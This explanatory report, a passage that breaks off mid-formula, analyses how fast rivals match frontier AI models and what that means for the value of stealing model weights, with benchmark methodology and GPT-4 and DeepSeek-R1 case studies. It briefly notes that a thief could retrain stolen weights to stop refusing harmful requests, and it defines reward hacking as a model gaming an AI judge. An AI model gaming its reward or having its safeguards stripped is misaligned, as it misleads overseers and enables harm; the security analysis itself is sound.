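# How quickly rivals match frontier AI models, and what that means for the cost of model theft

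## What does a thief gain by stealing a model that rivals will soon match?

A frontier model is an AI model that equals or surpasses the most capable models of its time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the models in their data centres and let customers use them only through a service. Other developers follow some months behind, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. Governments and security researchers worry that a foreign state or a criminal group might break into a leading company and copy its best model. The thief's gain would depend partly on how long it would otherwise have waited for an equally good one.

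### What the weights are, and what stays behind

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which take up terabytes for the largest models. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model's output becomes useful.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights in its study of AI security because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into them. Producing them takes vast computing power, a huge body of data and refined algorithms. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model once the weights exist takes far less. The thief needs the architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and computing power, which RAND put at less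 than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief then has a working copy on its own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it and the thief can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests.

A thief who takes only a model's weights does not get the means to make another model. The thief is in about the same position as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these developers usually withhold the training code and data. Dave Banerjee similarly writes in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Banerjee allows that if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could extract secrets from them by questioning the model. A reader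 of the post doubted this, since current models do not describe how their developers trained them.

A thief who takes only a model's weights may leave behind something more valuable, the know-how used to build it. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the techniques and design know-how behind a model as a separate asset, spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. They note that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An adversary who took that knowledge could make years of progress in less time and apply it to every later model. Stolen weights capture only one model at one point in time, while the developer still has its researchers and whatever successor it is already training.

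Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, and Banerjee adds that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. Theft of weights alone is therefore the mildest case. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of even that, although RAND had already counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its day.

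### The argument from catching up

If a rival would have built an equal model seven months after the leader released its own, stealing the leader's weights on release day saves the rival at most seven months, however much the leader spent on training. OpenAI spent $78 million on GPT-4, but a thief who could have downloaded an equivalent for free a few months later gains only those months.

Another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but Banerjee doubts that the weights have much financial value. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen model adds little to what is already available. Selling public access to it would hardly be profitable either. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI, and a developer could recognise its own model by typing in a secret passphrase that it had trained the model to respond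 to. Banerjee calls the post hastily written, but its argument that a stolen model adds little rests on a single empirical premise, the size of the lag between open-weight and frontier models, which can be measured.

A US export rule used the same logic. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, announced controls on exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025.

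Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also saw little value in stealing the models of the day. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that GPT-4's weights would not help the Chinese government much without the underlying recipe. He feared the later theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because a country far behind could immediately use it for its own research and eliminate any American lead.

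Banerjee makes nearly the same exception, for models that a company uses internally before releasing them. Banerjee's example is a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor. At that hypothetical rate, eight months with the model would yield forty months of research at the old pace, putting the thief far ahead of where it would have been had it waited. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research in this way may not be worth as much to steal.

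Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, is less ready to discount ordinary theft. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked him whether stolen weights lose value because a better generation soon follows. Nevo agreed that this is relevant to competition between countries, but thought a theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. He and Banerjee disagree largely about where the attacker would have been without the theft. Years is a reasonable estimate if the attacker would have had to build everything alone, but it is much too high if the attacker could soon have downloaded an equal model.

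### Counting the months

The argument reduces to a subtraction. Let R be the date on which the leader releases its model, and L the time to match, in months from that release until the thief would have had an equally good model without stealing. Let S be the date of the theft and D the set-up delay, the time the thief needs to get the stolen copy running. Then

time saved = max(0, (R + L) − (S + D))

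The first bracket is the counterfactual baseline, the date the thief would have reached the same level anyway. The second is the date it can use the stolen model. If the second date is later than the first, the difference is negative and the time saved is zero.

Take L = 7 months and D = 1 month, and count all dates in months from the release:

| Date of theft | Stolen copy usable | Equal model without theft | Time saved |
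|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | −1 | 7 | 8 months |
| Day of release | 1 | 7 | 6 months |
| 8 months after release | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Each month that the developer keeps the thief out reduces the gain by a month, until it reaches zero, in this example six months after release (L − D). A theft before release can save more than L, because the thief gets the model before the public does. That row assumes that the weights were finished two months before release. For models that a company holds back much longer, release dates are a poor guide to the head start.

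The one-month delay is an assumption. D could be far longer, and if it exceeded L, even a theft on the day of release would save no time. The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* considers a thief who has only the file. One contributor pointed out that the file would at least list the model's blocks of numbers and their sizes, probably with descriptive names, and that the thief could try the standard options for some missing details one at a time. Another guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was, and recalled that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. These are informal guesses. Both this contributor and a later one expected a real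 thief to take part of the code along with the weights, in which case the architecture would not be hard to work out.

The number of months a thief saves can understate the gain. Brief access to a model without safeguards may be enough for a serious attack, and the harm is no smaller if the developer has a better model a few months later. Nevo's main worry was this kind of misuse. A thief can also search the stolen copy for weaknesses that similar closed models share, a risk that Bengio and colleagues describe for open-weight models. And if the model speeds up research, each month saved is worth more than a month of research without it.

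### Whose time to match?

L differs from thief to thief. A leading rival laboratory has its own researchers and chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes three ways a laboratory with less computing power can keep up: it can improve its algorithms and data faster than the leader, reproduce the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models, for example by training on text they generate. A competitor that does these things well has a short L, so stealing the weights saves it little time, but it is also the thief best equipped to exploit the time it does save.

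The opposite is true for a state with skilled hackers and few chips. Aschenbrenner names Russia, Iran and North Korea as capable thieves. Such a state might need many years to train an equal model, if it managed at all, and a criminal group would presumably never do it. L is very large for these thieves when measured against their own efforts.

They do not have to rely on their own efforts, however. Once any developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the rival laboratory, the state and the criminal group can all download it on the same day. The time to match for a given thief is therefore the shorter of two waits:

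L = min(time to build an equal model, time until someone publishes one)

Weaker thieves gain at most months from stealing a model, even where their own programmes lag by years, because a published model will soon match the stolen one. This holds only while developers keep publishing models close to the frontier. Weaker thieves are also likely to take longer to set up a stolen model because they are short of chips and engineers, which further reduces their gain.

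The difference between thieves matters for a common objection to heavy security spending, which is that China is catching up anyway. In *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of a task force on protecting AI companies against the most capable states, Thiergart (2025) answered mainly that two closely matched countries have a growing incentive to sabotage each other's models. This is a reason for security even if China gains nothing by copying the weights. She added that other states with strong cyber forces would still have reasons to attack. For those states, the relevant wait is until they can download an equally capable model, regardless of what Chinese laboratories can build for themselves.

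Estimates of how long rivals take to catch up vary a good deal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. A thief who stole a closed model on release day and took a month to set it up would therefore have that hacking ability 3 to 6 months sooner than by waiting for an open-weight match. AISI describes the same gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. The theft would shorten that time by 3 to 6 months.

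Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average lag of 3 months in general ability, so a thief who steals a model on release day would gain 2 months. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at roughly a year, which would make the gain about 11 months. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

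## How is the time it takes to catch up measured?

Epoch AI estimated a lag of 3 months, while Bengio and colleagues estimated roughly a year using the same index. To convert test results into a lag in months, an analyst must decide when one model is as good as another and which two dates to subtract. Either decision can change the answer by several months.

### From many benchmarks to one score

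A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Two models are easy to compare if both have been tested on the same benchmark and it was neither trivial nor impossible for either of them. Models released a few years apart seldom meet these conditions, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and testers switch to harder benchmarks, often without running the old models on them.

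Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with the same problem among pupils who answer different questions. It estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from the record of right and wrong answers. The chance of a right answer rises with ability minus difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the method to AI systems and also describes a question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.

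The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from a version of this method that treats a whole benchmark as a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises towards 100% as ability increases.

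Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense about what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated an ability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The scores differ by only ten percentage points after two and a half years of progress because the test had become too easy. A harder benchmark would separate the two models far better.

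Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the results on one scale. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder, and a new model tested only on the hard benchmark can then be compared with an old model tested only on the easy one. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, requires at least four results for each model, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

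The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with individual questions. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) used the simplest form of the theory, in which questions differ in difficulty but not in slope:

chance of solving a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

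Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks lack question-by-question results. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in two would nearly double its influence on the index, even though the questions stayed the same. They also acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A follower can therefore match a model's overall score but remain behind in the skill that a thief wants.

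### Three measures, three answers

Time to match is the number of months from the release of a leader's model until a follower releases one that scores at least as high. Backward lag is the number of months since the frontier first reached the level of the follower's newest model. The score gap is the difference in points between leader and follower on the same day. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) draws much the same distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking gaps, and notes that people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one.

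All three can be worked out from the table of scores that Epoch AI published with its analysis of January to May 2026. These are some of its entries:

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9–157.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
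| Kimi K2.5 | open | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

On these scores, the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It came out 256 days after GPT-5, so the time to match was 8.4 months. Its backward lag was only 5.0 months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had brought the frontier to Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 just 153 days earlier. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the score gap between it and GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier model, was 6.1 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap corresponds to 5.3 months of progress.

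The two lags differ partly because scores rise in steps, when developers release new models. On 19 April the best open-weight score was still below GPT-5's, and the backward lag was 8.4 months. The next day Moonshot released a model that beat both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and the lag fell to 5.0 months. It then grew by a day each day, reaching 6.3 months by 28 May, when Epoch AI's analysis ended.

Backward lag also leaves out every level that followers have yet to reach. Kimi K2.6 scored almost 2 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so the five months are the age of a model that was still ahead of it. No open-weight model in the table had matched Gemini 3 Pro by 28 May, so its time to match was already more than 6.3 months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it. With that score, Kimi K3 probably matched Gemini 3 Pro, which would make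 the time to match at most 7.9 months.

The scores are also uncertain, as the wide intervals show. Thirteen days before Kimi K2.6 came out, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, which came within 0.06 points of GPT-5. That gap is too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, which changes old scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, has a score of 147.1 in one of its tables and 147.3 in another. Counting GLM-5.1 as a match would shorten the time to match only to 8.0 months. Kimi K2.5 could make a larger difference, because its score of 148.2 is well inside GPT-5's interval. If it was actually as capable as GPT-5, the time to match was 5.7 months.

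CAISI's tests support the longer figure. On its benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, four days after Kimi K2.6.

### The measure that belongs in the formula

In the formula for time saved, L is the time to match. Using a backward lag instead can make the answer badly wrong.

Suppose a thief had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release and needed a month to set it up. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table at the time was a version of Qwen3 that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in July 2025. o3 had first reached that level in April, so the backward lag was 3.7 months. An analyst who used that figure for L would have estimated that the theft saved 2.7 months. But the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, which came 8.4 months after GPT-5, so the theft would have saved 7.4 months.

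Some of that error comes from the steps, but the two lags can differ even if progress is perfectly smooth. If leader and follower both improve along straight lines, then

backward lag = score gap ÷ leader's speed

time to match = score gap ÷ follower's speed

If a leader is 7 points ahead of a follower and gains 14 points a year, the backward lag is 6 months, because the leader was at the follower's current score 6 months ago. If the follower gains 7 points a year, its time to match is a full year. The two measures are equal only when the leader and follower improve at the same rate, and a slower follower's time to match is always longer than its backward lag.

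A score gap doesn't measure time, and its size depends on the choice of scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Time to match depends on which of two models scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so stretching the upper part of the scale would change the score gaps there but not the time to match.

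Nobody knows the time to match until a follower has caught up, but anyone can calculate a backward lag on the day a new model appears. On 3 December 2026, for example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) already put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates backward lags on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and warns that they don't measure the distance to the best closed model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored nine points higher.

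For a model that nobody has matched yet, L has to be forecast. scaling01 did this for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in April 2026, by drawing straight lines through the best American and the best Chinese scores. The Chinese line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the model's release, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The backward lag between the same two lines was 6.1 months. The Mythos score is uncertain and Chinese progress may not stay on its line, but the forecast at least concerns the model that a thief would have taken.

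### Public and private tests

Developers may train a model on a public benchmark's questions by accident, because the questions are widely available online, or deliberately train it on similar tasks to raise its score. Either makes the model look more capable than it is. If followers do this more than leaders, they appear to catch up sooner than they do. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks, and for that reason warns that its index may understate the gap.

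According to DeepSeek's own published results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. But CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, they scored 46% and 63% respectively.

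Tuning may not explain all of this. CAISI's tests also require different skills, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may be weaker at long programming tasks whether or not the questions are public. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. It also ran the model on rented chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to rule out a faulty set-up. That check matters because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a mistake by the host would lower the score and make the lag look longer.

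The measured lag also depends on what the tests cover. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's backward lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index goes to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at hacking tests alone and finds a backward lag at the upper end of AISI's range. For a thief who wants a model for hacking, the relevant lag is the one measured on hacking tests.

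Comparisons over several years have a further weakness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to judge all past models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. The models of 2023 all do so badly on today's hard tests that the scores hardly distinguish between them, so a lag measured for that year may be mostly noise.

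### When is a follower level?

Epoch AI estimates an average backward lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To judge this, it made many slightly different data sets by drawing benchmark results at random, with repeats, and refitted the index to each. If the open-weight model beat an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag would have been six months under a stricter definition that requires the open-weight model's main score to be higher.

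The 5% rule favors followers. A model with few or inconsistent results has a very uncertain score, so it will beat a better model in some of the refits, which makes the lag look shorter. The rule is useful for judging whether followers could already have caught up. Estimating what a thief gains depends on when a follower probably caught up, and the stricter version comes closer to measuring that.

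A follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models, so its lag depends on which one it is measured from. Kimi K2.6 lies between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag is 5.0 months from the better of the two and 6.4 months from the weaker. scaling01 reports both kinds of figure but prefers to fit smooth lines through the successive best models on each side and measure the distance between the lines, and CAISI also fits lines. This prevents a single release from moving the result by months and shows whether the gap is growing, but the result then depends on the shape of the line, and the fit averages out any real break in the trend. Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months when measured from neighbouring models and 6.1 months between the lines, because the model was ahead of the Chinese trend. A thief waiting to download a model can use it on the day it comes out, whatever the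 trend, so actual release dates are better for measuring past waits, while lines are more useful for forecasts.

An analyst can also measure the gap on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined score. The analyst sets a series of thresholds, for instance at every 5% of the maximum score, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first to pass several thresholds that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 then passed on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months at each. If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the analyst counts the pair only once. The method works only if testers ran all the important models. Otherwise the model that really crossed a threshold first may be missing from the data, and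 someone has to judge whether to discard the gap.

Each of these gaps is a time to match for one level of one skill. An analyst can date a gap by when it opened or when it closed, so the 4.3 months could describe September 2024 or January 2025. Dating gaps by their opening would make followers look too fast in recent months, because the only recent gaps with a known length are those that closed quickly. Dating them by their closing avoids this distortion and lets the analyst compare the latest gaps fairly with older ones. But it also makes the measure backward-looking, because it describes gaps that followers have just closed, while a thief who steals today's best model is interested in one that has just opened.

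### Which dates count?

Developers finish a model before they release it, sometimes long before. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Alibaba's July version of Qwen3 has a backward lag of 3.3 months measured from o3's release, or 7.1 months measured from its announcement, assuming that the December version of o3 was already as good as the released one. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its official launch, according to scaling01.

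Outsiders rarely know when training ended, so almost everyone uses release dates. The formula for time saved still works if L also starts at the release. Starting L at the end of training while keeping R as the release date would count the weeks in between twice. The follower's release date is the right end point for a thief who would otherwise have to wait to download the follower's model. A thief that is a rival laboratory could use its own model as soon as training finished, so the release date makes L somewhat too long in that case.

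The calculation should also include models that nobody has matched yet. On 28 May 2026, for example, an analyst knew how long it had taken to match GPT-5, but knew only that matching Gemini 3 Pro would take more than 6.3 months. Leaving Gemini 3 Pro out would bias the average downwards, because the unmatched models include those that are hardest to match. Treating 6.3 months as its final figure would have the same effect. The calculation omits models that companies never release.

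## How long did rivals take to match GPT-4 and o1?

No rival matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for nearly a year after its release in March 2023, and no downloadable model matched it for 14 to 16 months. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek took just over four months to publish a model that scored higher. These times depend on what counts as a match, and the o1 figure also depends on which of two o1 releases you count from.

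### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Epoch AI gives that first version an ECI score of 125.8. Its rivals' next models fell well short. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.1 in July, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.6 in December. These are the models that first reached GPT-4's level or came within a fraction of a point of it, with Epoch AI's estimates of the computing operations used to train them:

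| Model | Developer | Weights | Release | ECI | Months after GPT-4 | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | – | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | closed | 4 March 2024 | 126.6 | 11.7 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | open | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | 13.8 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 23 July 2024 | 127.8 | 16.3 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
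| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | open | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | 18.2 | 7.8 × 10^24 |

Google may have matched GPT-4 slightly before Anthropic did. It announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, 11.1 months after GPT-4, and the model's score of 132.3 is far higher than GPT-4's. But that score combines results from versions that Google released in May and September, so it doesn't show how good the model was in February. Either way, the first closed rival took 11 to 12 months.

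The first open-weight match is harder to date because DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.2 points below GPT-4, a gap far smaller than GPT-4's uncertainty interval of 118.6 to 130.4. If DeepSeek-V2 counts as a match, open-weight and Chinese models both took 13.8 months to catch up. If a higher score is required, open-weight models took 16.3 months, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and Chinese models took 18.2 months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14, about as long as the wait for DeepSeek-V2.

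Epoch AI had already concluded in November 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. According to Time, the researchers, led by Ben Cottier, analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open and closed models on benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used for training, because more of it has usually produced a more capable model. They concluded that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

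Computing power is the weaker of the two measures because better algorithms let later models perform as well with less of it. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the operations, so an analyst who looked only at computing power would have thought it much weaker.

The wait was similar on WeirdML, a very different test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It was designed to require careful thought. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, by WeirdML's creators, finds that Llama 3.1 405B took 13.3 months to match GPT-4. That counts from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the earliest that could handle inputs long enough for the test.

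Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models tracked at the time of its release. It ranked that high because the frontier had hardly moved since GPT-4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored only 2.7 points higher than the original GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, rather than smarter. The frontier had reached Llama's level just ten weeks before Llama's release, leaving aside Gemini 1.5 Pro and its combined score.

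The backward lag was therefore very short, but the time to match was very long. A thief who stole GPT-4 on release day and took a month to set it up would have had it running 15.3 months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

A thief could have gained even more by stealing GPT-4 before its release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training it in early August 2022, 218 days before releasing it. Anthropic released a matching model 19 months after training finished, and Meta did so after 23.5 months. Allowing the same month for set-up, a theft in August 2022 would have saved 22.5 months compared with Meta's timeline, assuming the model was already as good as the one OpenAI released.

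### Did DeepSeek-R1 match o1?

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a type that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 (ECI score 135.3) and the full model in December (142.3). Shortly before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, Epoch AI found that o1 led the best model that anyone could download, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and by 29 points on a set of hard maths problems.

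DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. In the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare it with the version of o1 dated 17 December and with V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had released in December:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
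| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 beats o1 on five of the ten benchmarks for which the paper has o1 scores. DeepSeek took those scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may not have tested under the same conditions. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have inflated its own results much. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* gives R1 a score of 69% on GPQA-Diamond in an independent test, close to DeepSeek's 71.5%.

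If R1 was as good as the full o1, the time to match was 34 days (1.1 months), or 1.5 months counting from 5 December, when OpenAI first published o1. Counting from o1-preview gives 4.3 months, but o1-preview is a different target, seven ECI points below the full model. R1 scored 139.3, four points above o1-preview and three below o1.

The ECI therefore supports 4.3 months as the time to match o1-preview. It doesn't support one month as the time to match o1. On the same index, the first open-weight models to overtake the full o1 were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in the same week of July 2025, about seven months after o1. DeepSeek's own updated R1, released on 28 May 2025, had come within about half a point after 5.3 months. (DeepSeek-V3 also has a higher ECI score than o1-preview, but its entry includes an improved version from March 2025.)

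R1 did worst on tests that differed from the problems in DeepSeek's training. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had it work through tasks on its own. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on general tasks, about level with the frontier in September 2024. But on AI research tasks it was only comparable to GPT-4o, and worse than every other frontier model. V3 showed a similar gap. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts it level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general tasks, but only with the older Claude 3 Opus on AI research.

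R1 also failed to match o1 on WeirdML. The improved version released in May 2025 narrowed the gap but still fell short, and later Chinese models, including Qwen3 and Kimi K2, only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched o1 on the benchmark. WeirdML's creators call their conclusions tentative because they had so little data.

Cloutier and colleagues give an answer between these. On their benchmarks for reasoning models, the original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and the May version of R1 closed that gap. They put the lag at 8.5 months from the release of o1-preview, which is 5.3 months from the release of the full o1. They add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work.

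R1's weaknesses partly reflect what DeepSeek trained it to do. Guo and colleagues write that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt takes too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. Its weakness on obscure facts probably comes from V3, which scored 25% on SimpleQA, 13 points below GPT-4o's 38%. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumes, then most of o1's 17-point lead over R1 on that test existed before either company trained its reasoning model.

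The estimated value of a theft depends heavily on which of these measures is used. If the thief needed a month for set-up, stealing the full o1 on 17 December 2024 would have saved almost no time according to DeepSeek's benchmarks, about six months according to the ECI, and longer still according to WeirdML. On familiar benchmarks, R1 did come unusually close to the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, which measures how long open models took to cross a series of score thresholds, finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release, although some of its older scores come from the developers themselves.

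### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say DeepSeek did not include them deliberately.

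DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, without showing it how to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program could check, either by comparing the model's final answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running its code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

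DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning because, during long training, a model tends to find answers that score well with such a judge without being correct. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The method for turning rewards into new weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. DeepSeek used groups of 16. GRPO then calculates how each answer did compared with the rest of its group:

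A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

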